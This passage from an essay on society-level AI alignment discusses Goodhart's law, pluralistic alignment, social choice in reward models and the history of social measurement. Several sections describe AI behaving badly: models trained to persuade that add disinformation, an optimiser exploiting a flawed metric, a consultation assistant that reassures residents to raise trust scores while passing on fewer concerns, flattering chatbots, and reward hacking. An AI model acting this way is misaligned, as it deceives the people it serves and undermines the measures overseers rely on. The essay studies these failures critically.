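*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) came closest to testing social measures. El and Zou trained two small models to win over customers, voters and social media users, all simulated by language models. On social media, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm they examined. In the tenth, the other model's social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so competing for attention doesn't always make a model less honest. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

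### Facebook and the English health service

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site but that the time would be more valuable. Internal documents published by The Wall Street Journal in 2021 describe how the company scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. A post that started an argument of 20 substantial comments would therefore score 600, six times as much as a post with 100 likes.

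Publishers and politicians noticed the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from 50% to 80% negative. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

The party's estimate is weak evidence by itself, because politics might have become angrier anyway. A later change provides stronger evidence. According to The Washington Post, when Facebook stopped giving the angry emoji any weight in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

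Targets worked better in the English health service. In 2000 the government promised that by 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department, and managers who missed such targets could lose their jobs. The National Audit Office found that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

Some of this was gaming. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied the targets, describe ambulances waiting outside hospitals so that the four-hour clock would not start. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to meet a separate eight-minute target. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 people lost their sight as a result.

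But patients also gained. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%, although it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service without the same sanctions. Long waits for planned treatment fell further in England, and they found no general decline in the care that officials watched less closely, so the harm in Bristol does not seem to have been typical.

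One likely reason for the difference is that emergency patients want a short wait in itself, so hospitals that reduced waits honestly were helping them. A long comment is only a sign that two people may have had a worthwhile exchange, and people also write long comments when they fight. Researchers who need a target for society-level alignment should therefore prefer measures of what people value directly, such as whether they get an answer from the council, to measures of what usually accompanies it, such as how many messages they send the council.

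### What AI adds

Officials find only some of the flaws in a measure because they have limited time to look. Suppose one plan in 1,000 raises a city's score without helping anyone. An official who considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while an AI that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one. If the useless plans also get the highest scores, as the faulty towns did, the AI will choose one of them. A measure that has worked well for human officials for decades could therefore fail soon after AI takes over the planning.

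AI can also help inspectors, since it can read every hospital record instead of a sample. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the danger depends on whether AI's ability to optimize grows faster than people's ability to oversee it. It predicts that when oversight falls behind, measures will quickly stop reflecting the goals they are meant to track.

AI also adds influence over the people whose answers make up the measure. A hospital can falsify its waiting times, but it has little power to change whether people think four hours is a long wait. An assistant that talks to residents every day may be able to change their opinion of their council.

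### When the system being scored shapes the answers

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic app that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill. Other predictions make themselves come true, as when a video site predicts that someone will like a video and so shows it prominently.

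If publishing a forecast y leads to an outcome R(y), the forecast comes true when R(y) = y. Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of residents who will trust the council, and the actual share turns out to be 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% comes true, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. A forecast of 70% would produce only 62%.

More than one forecast can be accurate. If residents mostly believe what they think their neighbors believe, a forecast of 20% or 80% might come true, whichever the city published. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however much the predictions affect people, but that these predictions are often undesirable. A good record of accuracy would therefore not show that the city had published the better forecast.

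Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a system can do well in such a setting by learning what people are like or by steering them toward something that suits it better. Steering is what ruins a trust survey. Suppose a city pays the company that runs its consultation assistant according to how many residents say they trust the process:

| What the assistant does | Concerns that reach the council | Residents who trust the process |
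|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 50% |
| Passes on concerns more completely | 80% | 60% |
| Tells residents that the council is listening | 50% | 70% |
| Reassures residents and passes on fewer concerns | 20% | 60% |

The company earns the most by reassuring people. A city that saw only the survey could not distinguish an assistant that passed on 80% of residents' concerns from one that passed on 20%. Auditing the survey wouldn't help, because every resident answered sincerely.

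Experiments suggest that AI can shift such answers at least slightly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more certain that they were right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers about 9% higher, so a company that optimized for trust would have picked the version with the worse effect.

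The influence can extend to people's opinions of other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Users of a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. The difference is small, but a national survey of social well-being could record such a decline even if people met just as often.

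Großmann warns that AI could even change the values by which people later judge it. A city could detect some of this by keeping the assistant out of a few randomly chosen districts and comparing residents' answers. It could also use the bus depot measurement, which starts with interviews before residents open an assistant. After years of daily use, though, the assistant might already have shaped residents' concerns.

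### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use an indicator only for monitoring, so that nobody gains by raising it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly recommends that AI developers keep evidence of quality that is independent of the score they optimize. But an indicator without consequences may not change anything. English hospitals probably cut their waiting times more than Scottish ones partly because their managers were afraid of missing the targets. Journalists also turn published figures into league tables, which can make an indicator a target even if the government doesn't want one.

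Keeping measures secret or rotating them reduces the benefit of gaming them. Suppose a government keeps 50 measures of how well councils serve residents and draws five of them after each year ends. A council that games one measure benefits only one year in ten, while a council that raises all 50 by improving its service benefits every year. But residents can't challenge a measure they can't see, so permanent secrecy would take away some of the control the measure was meant to protect. Drawing from a public list avoids most of this problem, though the government would have to pay to collect all 50.

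Random audits work well against false records. If 5% of a hospital's recorded waiting times are false and inspectors check 50 at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one false record. But audits take skilled staff and miss any harm that leaves the records accurate. At the Bristol eye hospital, for example, inspectors who checked the waiting times of new patients would have found nothing wrong.

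Another option is to optimize less. In the example of the 10,000 towns, a government that chose ten at random from the top 1,000 could expect a real gain of about 17 points, while one that took the top ten would gain nothing. Heitzig and Potham similarly have their robot favor high-scoring actions without always choosing the best. It is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that a standard penalty for moving too far from a model's original behavior had the same effect as ending training early. It did not give a better true score for the same amount of movement. To find where the true score peaks, someone has to measure the true goal from time to time. Competition makes restraint harder, since a company that stops early may lose customers to one that continues.

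People can also revise a measure once they see how it fails, as Facebook did with the angry emoji. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for AI training, using feedback to correct a proxy until optimizing it does no worse than following a chosen reference policy. Revising a public measure is slow, invites lobbying by everyone who does well under the old version, and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Facebook gave the angry emoji some weight for more than two years after its 2018 announcement, and its users had no vote on it.

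Ruan and colleagues combine several of these safeguards. They want the public to help set the weights, and they would reject a project if any kind of well-being fell below an agreed minimum or any group suffered an unacceptable loss, however good the total. This would stop an AI from trading away people's relationships for higher incomes. But each minimum is another target, and an AI could keep each score barely above it, much as English emergency departments sent many patients home or to a ward just before the four-hour limit.

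### Which kind of alignment the law rules out

Goodhart's law is a strong argument against writing down a measure of a healthy society and having an AI maximize it without limit. Ruan and colleagues agree. They propose a formula, but say the score it produces should not be used on its own as an AI's reward function.

Goodhart's law affects intent alignment as well as society-level alignment. Chatbots became flattering partly because companies trained them on users' ratings, which are a proxy for good answers, but researchers kept working on intent alignment.

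Goodhart's law is also a much weaker objection to research that changes an AI system or a rule and uses a measure to find out what happened. In the proposed trial of planning consultations, nobody would train the assistants to increase the share of concerns that reached the council. Researchers would still have to guard against the mildest form of the law, because if they tried 20 procedures and reported only the one with the best result, they would overstate that procedure's benefit, just as the government overrated the luckiest cities. They could correct this by testing the procedure again in new towns.

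The danger would return if the procedure worked and a ministry began to pay councils according to the same measure. Researchers would then need a separate check, such as interviews by people with no stake in the result, and residents would need a way to get the measure changed. A city could test the residents' safeguard before relying on it by putting a plainly bad measure into a trial scheme and timing how long residents took to have it removed.

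## Whether pluralistic alignment already covers collective control

Residents who can get a bad measure removed have some control over the system that uses it. Pluralistic alignment instead aims to make AI reflect the differing values of many people. It already has definitions, training methods and benchmarks, so if it also gave people collective control, researchers would hardly need a separate program for society-level alignment.

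### Three ways to reflect disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window of publicly acceptable ideas, if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a viewpoint when asked. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

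Suppose someone asks whether the council should approve the apartments on the bus depot site. Half the residents would approve them only if the footpath stays, 30% would approve them as designed, and 20% would reject them.

| Form | How the model answers |
|---|---|
| Overton | It sets out all three positions and the reasons for each |
| Steerable | If a user asks for the view of someone who puts housing first, it argues for approving the apartments as designed |
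| Distributional | Over 100 separate conversations, it favors approval with the footpath about 50 times, approval as designed 30 times and refusal 20 times |

An Overton model can give a fringe view the same space as a common one, and a steerable model can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions if they are popular, and someone has to choose the population it should match. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whom a model should be aligned to.

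The choice of population matters even when a model appears to match it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show this with an example that applies well to the depot. Suppose half of the residents are parents, and 80% of parents but only 20% of other residents want to keep the footpath. A model that reverses the two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still correctly predicts 50% support overall.

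### How well current models do

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) measured Overton pluralism by asking 1,208 people how well models' answers represented their own views. On average, the models covered only about 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on a question. Cautious answers do not solve this. In *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, which the coverage score does not measure.

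Distributional pluralism often gets worse during training. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training stage that makes them helpful and safe. They measured the distance between each model's answers and people's answers, with 0 meaning an exact match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and nearly all the other models they tested also moved away from human opinion. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes models that still favor one dominant answer when the public is divided. It proposes having a model answer from the perspectives of people with different backgrounds and then combining the predictions. This helped on divided questions and did not worsen results where most people agreed.

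Steerable pluralism is hard to check from answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied whether models follow an organization's way of making decisions. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the organization's policy. A planning office could therefore have an assistant that usually reaches the right decision for reasons the office would reject.

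### How training turns many opinions into one score

Part of the trouble comes from the way companies turn annotators' comparisons of answers into a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 0.4 predicts 60% to 40%. This works well if annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If they really disagree, the company is combining conflicting preferences as an election does, even if it doesn't intend to.

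Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data and no restrictions on the scores, the method is an election by Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60 residents most want the council to approve the apartments as designed, followed by approval with the footpath, then refusal. The other 40 most want approval with the footpath, followed by refusal, then approval as designed. Approval as designed beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. Approval with the footpath loses that contest but beats refusal by 100 to 0, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. That may be a good compromise, but nobody asked the residents whether they wanted this voting rule.

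The result also depends on how many versions of each answer the model generates. If the company adds three paraphrases of "approve as designed", which residents like as much as the original, that answer's average becomes 54% and the average for approval with the footpath drops to 52%. The winner changes even though no resident has changed their mind. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving near-duplicates less weight, but they then have to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

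The company then trains the model to favor high-scoring answers. In an idealized version, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose there are only two answers, the model originally gives each half the time, and 60% of people prefer the first. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, which matches opinion. Stronger training exaggerates the majority, so the model gives the first answer 88% of the time with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10.

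*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic failure. It tests reward learning against axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires a method to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the reward model can produce that ranking. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can violate both axioms when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

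This happens because the features tie the scores of different answers together. Suppose the score depends only on length, and annotators compare answers of 100, 110 and 300 words. Every annotator prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one, but 70% prefer the 300-word answer to both. The best-fitting score rises with length, so it ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, against everyone's wishes. Ge and colleagues show that such failures can occur even when each annotator's ranking fits the features perfectly.

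The theorem shows that failures exist, not that they are common, and companies usually train the features as well as the weights. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms in their model. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy's *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that produced 16% fewer violations than the standard one on real annotators' judgments. Researchers are making progress, but a reward model that satisfied every axiom would still belong to the company that trained it.

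### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on a list of written principles, called a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to supply the principles:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people with no familiarity with generative AI.
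2. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement that 86% of both groups supported would score 0.74, while one with 98% and 70% support would score only 0.69.
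5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

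On political survey questions, however, the public's model matched American opinion slightly less well, scoring 2 to 3 points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality. If so, the model scored lower on a benchmark of distributional pluralism for withholding opinions, as the public had asked it to.

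*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than the usual approach but also a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support protects a large minority that votes together, but does little for a small minority spread across both groups. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this. A successor, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), combines the public's wishes with experts' knowledge.

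The participants influenced what the model learned, but the researchers set the cutoff, merged similar statements and decided what was relevant. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution could not give the model that ability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover organizational or governance decisions, such as whether a company should release a model.

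### A perfect mirror that its owner can retrain

Suppose a company supplies the city with an assistant that passes every test of pluralism. It presents all the reasonable views about the bus depot, argues faithfully for any of them, and reproduces the exact split of opinion in each neighborhood. If the developer became a more valuable customer than the city, the company could still retrain the assistant to treat the footpath as a minor point, and nobody in the city could stop it.

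No test of how well the assistant reflects residents can show whether they control it, because the current version would get the same scores whether or not they had any power over the next one. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point about slaves with kind masters, who may get everything they want but are still not free.

| Power | What residents could do with it | What the perfect mirror gives them instead |
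|---|---|---|
| To decide | Set a rule that the company must follow | A record of the rule they would have chosen |
| To contest | Challenge an answer before someone who can change it | An accurate account of their complaint |
| To reverse | Bring back last month's version, or stop using the assistant | A correct report that they want it back |

People can also have these powers over a system that represents them badly. If the assistant misjudged half the neighborhoods but residents could vote to replace it, they would have more control over it than over the perfect one.

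The thought experiment assumes that the company keeps the model. If the city downloaded its own copy, the company could no longer retrain it, but the officials who ran the city's computers could. Residents would then need the same three powers over their council.

### Where people could have a say

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat alignment as only one part of collective control. They go through the development of an AI system, look for decisions that the people it affects could make together, and give a voting method for most of these decisions.

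| Stage | What people could decide | How they could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | What standards a system must meet before anyone may use it | Elect a set of standards, and take the median of the thresholds people propose |
| Training data | Which kinds of data to use, and in what proportions | Combine everyone's preferred proportions |
| Design | How much accuracy to give up for lower energy use or clearer explanations | Let people rule out the options they find unacceptable |
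| Fine-tuning | Which principles the model should follow | Elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee |
| Release | Whether the system has met the standards | Make an explicit collective decision |
| Everyday use | Which sources the system may consult | Use the same methods as for training data |

They also suggest ways to measure whether public input has any effect. Researchers could compare a system's answers with and without a person's stated preferences, and count how often stating those preferences made the result worse for that person. Testing for equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone would pass.

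The framework covers how to make decisions in much more detail than how to contest or reverse them. It doesn't cover monitoring after release, when residents would discover most of the problems. It also excludes the company from the list of stakeholders, on the grounds that companies "ultimately decide" what the system should look like. This is realistic, but it leaves the problem of the perfect mirror unsolved, because every vote in the table is only advice unless a law or contract binds the company.

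To test whether a public vote binds a company, researchers could look at cases where the company and the public disagree. Before a vote on ten of a model's settings, the company would privately tell an auditor which options it preferred. If the public chose the company's preferred option on six settings, and the company adopted only those six choices, it could announce that it had followed the public 60% of the time, although the vote had changed nothing. Researchers could better judge the public's power from the four settings where the two disagreed, particularly if the auditor checked them again a year later.

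### What representation contributes

Defenders of pluralistic alignment can reply that control is of little use to people whose views never reach the decision. If a summary leaves out the footpath, councillors cannot act on it, even if residents can later vote them out. This is a good argument about systems that carry people's opinions to decision-makers, but it does not apply to every system. A city can control the software that times its traffic lights even if that software doesn't represent anyone's opinions.

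Steerability also gives individuals some control. A resident who can tell her assistant to argue from her point of view does not have to persuade her neighbors first. But the company decides which viewpoints the assistant may adopt, and her settings affect only her own conversations.

Pluralistic alignment is also further along by the four tests. It has stated targets, benchmarks on which models clearly fail, and training methods that researchers can compare. It is less certain that its results carry over. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites research in which survey tests of models' cultural values gave unstable results that did not extend reliably to other questions. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that measured Overton pluralism separately for countries or for groups within them, so how well a model covers a nation's views may be weak evidence of how well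 it covers one neighborhood's.

These benchmarks could still help residents exercise control. A city could run the same coverage test before and after each update to its assistant, using concerns that residents had raised in interviews. If the new version no longer mentioned the footpath, residents would know before the council relied on that version. They would then need a contract that let them refuse the update.

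## What earlier fields built on broad social goals show

A city can run a coverage test on every update to check part of the vague demand that an assistant should represent residents. Researchers in several older fields made progress in a similar way, by taking a broad social goal, such as prosperity or privacy, and defining part of it precisely enough to measure and try to improve. Each definition left out things that people cared about.

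### National income

For centuries, governments judged their economies by whatever figures they had. As Cobb and Rixford (1998) recount in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, English writers in the seventeenth century treated the balance of trade as a measure of the whole economy. Customs inspectors recorded ships' cargoes, so trade was almost the only part of the economy with statistics.

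When the Great Depression began, the US government had no official figure for the nation's total income. The Senate asked for an estimate in 1932, and the economist Simon Kuznets delivered one in 1934. Roughly, he counted the market value of what the economy produced, minus what it used up in production. If a farmer sells wheat for $1, a miller turns it into $2 of flour and a baker turns that into $5 of bread, their sales add up to $8, but the economy has produced only $5 of bread. By this definition, national income had fallen by about half between 1929 and 1932.

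The estimates became a policy tool during the Second World War. In 1942 Kuznets and his colleague Robert Nathan used them to show that the US military's production targets were higher than the economy could meet, and the military eventually lowered them.

Kuznets left unpaid housework out of national income and warned that the measure was a poor guide to a nation's welfare. National income also does not measure who has influence. If AI did nearly all the work and a few owners kept the proceeds, it could reach a record high while most people lost their leverage over institutions.

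### Kidney exchange

Market design is the branch of economics that designs rules for allocating things, including things people cannot legally buy. Its goal of a fair and efficient allocation is vague, but kidney exchange made part of it exact. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. US law forbids buying a kidney, but two such families can swap donors.

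In 2004 and 2005, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to organize these swaps on a larger scale. In the simplest version, the task is to arrange as many compatible swaps as possible, with each patient-donor pair taking part in at most one. Suppose there are four pairs, and pair 1 can swap with pair 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. All four patients get kidneys if doctors match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but only two do if doctors match 2 with 3, because 1 and 4 then have no one to swap with.

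Almost everyone accepted the number of transplants as a measure, and researchers could estimate it from medical data before any surgeon operated. Roth and his colleagues then helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange. They also needed political support, and in 2007 Congress confirmed that a swap does not count as payment.

The simple model left out the hospitals. Suppose pairs 2 and 3 are at the same hospital. Both patients get kidneys whether the hospital arranges the swap itself or sends them to a national program, but the program adds paperwork and delay. The hospital therefore has little reason to take part, so patients 1 and 4 may not get kidneys. In 2019 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that hospitals still arranged most US exchanges themselves. They estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase transplants by 30% to 63%.

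Kidney exchange was also unusually easy politically, because a swap helps both patients. Reforming the US system for kidneys from dead donors was harder, partly because moving one patient up the waiting list moves another down. Most decisions about institutions involve similar tradeoffs between people.

### Differential privacy

Organizations used to protect people's privacy by removing names from data. In the 1990s, Massachusetts released state employees' hospital records without names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor's records by matching his date of birth, sex and zip code to a voter list.

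In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a definition that does not depend on guessing what an attacker already knows. A method M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results. In other words, changing one person's record cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely.

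Suppose a council wants to know how many residents let an AI write their letters. It asks each resident to flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A resident who used AI says "yes" 75% of the time, and one who didn't says it 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether a resident used AI, but the council can still estimate the total. If 40% say "yes", the true share is about 30%, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

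The table shows how much protection different values of ε give. The last column is for someone who knows everyone else's record and starts out 50% sure about yours.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | How sure that person could become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Privacy losses also add up. If an agency publishes two results, each with an ε of 0.5, the total loss is at most 1. Engineers can therefore build a large private system from small private parts. Großmann argues that this is impossible for alignment.

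The definition does not specify which ε to use. The US Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, under a slightly looser version of the definition, for the 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts. That value would let the odds change by a factor of more than 300 million, though a real attacker would probably learn far less. Even with ε this high, some users of the data complained that the noise made counts for small places less accurate.

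Differential privacy also permits some things people might call privacy violations. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more even if he never took part. Differential privacy only limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. It does not cover whether anyone should have collected the data.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Fairness was harder to define, because researchers found several reasonable definitions that conflicted. The best-known dispute was over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

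Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who receive a high-risk rating among those who do not reoffend. The base rate (p) is the share of the group that reoffends. The predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with high-risk ratings who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program does not rate high-risk.

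The identity follows from counting. The share of the group that reoffends and gets a high-risk rating is p × (1 − FNR). For each of these people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV others who get the rating but do not reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that gets the rating but does not reoffend. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

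In the data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a program has a predictive value of 60% and misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups. Among 1,000 defendants of each race, this is what would happen:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| High-risk and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| High-risk but do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
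| High-risk ratings that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 42% | 26% |

If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve an average of 1.9 months more than white defendants.

The program could remove this gap, without changing the share of reoffenders it misses, by giving high-risk ratings to more white defendants who would not reoffend. But then only 48% of its high-risk ratings for white defendants would be right, compared with 60% for black defendants. Better software cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness unless it never gives a high-risk rating to someone who would not reoffend, or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Otherwise, someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

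### What the fairness definitions left out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the broader criticism that the field commits an abstraction error by treating fairness as a property of software, when it belongs to the court or employer that uses the software. For example, COMPAS produces a score, but defendants care about whether the judge sends them to jail.

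A court can be unfair even when the program it uses to rate defendants passes its fairness test. Suppose the program passes because it gives 30% of non-reoffenders in each group a high-risk rating. If judges jail every black defendant with that rating but only two-thirds of the white defendants with it, they jail 30% of black non-reoffenders and 20% of white ones.

Selbst and colleagues also argue that a formula can leave out the procedure that makes a decision fair. US regulators become suspicious of a hiring test if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Computer scientists turned this rule into a mathematical definition of bias. In law, however, a rate below 80% only begins the argument. The employer can show that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

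The criticism has influenced the field. Raman and colleagues recommend procedures for finding out who uses a general-purpose AI system and how it affects them, rather than defining a fair result. But they report that researchers still measure the wider social harms too little, six years after Selbst and colleagues published their paper.

Society-level alignment partly avoids the abstraction error because it studies the council as well as the assistant, but its formulas can still make the same error. For example, Heitzig and Potham's power metric can rate an announcement above a vote because it counts individuals and has no term for what they can do together.

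Selbst and colleagues also warn against moving a definition of fairness from one setting to another, even between courts. This is a problem for the fourth test, which requires results that carry over. Methods may carry over better than definitions. For example, another city could interview its residents before they open an assistant, even if their concerns differed.

### The social indicators movement

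By the mid-1960s, economists were influential in Washington, and their forecasts of what the 1964 tax cut would do seemed accurate. Other social scientists wanted similar statistics for the rest of society. The 1966 book *Social Indicators* proposed a social report and a system of social accounts. NASA had sponsored the book to study how the space program affected American society. Between 1967 and 1973, Senator Walter Mondale and others introduced bills to create a Council of Social Advisers, modeled on the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Researchers published thousands of articles and books on social indicators.

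Congress never created the council. The federal government published three volumes of indicators, but political pressure turned them into charts without interpretation, and the series ended in 1981. Innes (1989), in *Disappointments and Legacies of Social Indicators*, reports that the movement's research center in Washington closed and that many observers considered the movement a failure.

Cobb and Rixford list political explanations, such as economic worries and growing distrust of government, as well as problems with the indicators themselves. Economists could add up cars and haircuts because both have prices, but nobody had a common unit for crime, health and education. Researchers also had no agreed way to decide whether a trend was good or bad. They had no theory of what caused a trend either, so an official who learned that crime had risen still didn't know what to do about it.

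Some researchers did not want to give advice yet. Eleanor Sheldon, who led the Social Science Research Council for most of the 1970s, opposed Mondale's proposal because she wanted better data and more basic research first. Her caution was reasonable, but political interest faded before the research was ready.

The missing theory cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had the same intellectual problems and still established regular social reports. Cobb and Rixford mention that these countries had welfare programs and governments that intended to intervene, so officials had more use for the figures. Even in the US, some useful parts of the effort survived, including a national survey of crime victims.

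Indicators of human influence could fail for the same reasons. A government could learn that labor's share of income had fallen and still not know how to give people more influence. Cobb and Rixford recommend that people who develop indicators also study causes, which would mean combining an index with experiments such as the cluster trials described earlier.

### What the famous successes can prove

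National income accounting and kidney exchange are famous because they worked, so we can learn little from them about the odds of success. Suppose 100 groups tried to build a technical field on a vague social goal. Forty found a precise definition, and ten of those succeeded, while all the groups without a definition failed. Thirty of the forty groups with a definition therefore failed too, but a historian who studied only the ten successes would find a precise definition every time and might conclude that having one is enough.

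Nobody seems to have made such a count for real fields. One way would be to list every research program that a large funder started in a particular year and find out what each had achieved 20 years later. Researchers would also need to decide what counts as success. Algorithmic fairness, for example, has produced thousands of papers, but that does not show that courts or employers have become fairer.

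The successes do show that a vague goal is not a fatal problem. They can't show that society-level alignment will probably succeed.

### When AI alignment was the vague subject

Critics once made similar complaints about AI alignment itself. Much of the early writing was about hypothetical superintelligent machines, and in 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

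*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, narrowed the subject to accidents in machine learning systems. It described five problems, using a cleaning robot as its main example:

1. Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
2. Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it should not switch off its camera.
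3. Scalable oversight: it should learn to do the job well even though people can check only some of its work.
4. Safe exploration: it can try new ways to mop, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
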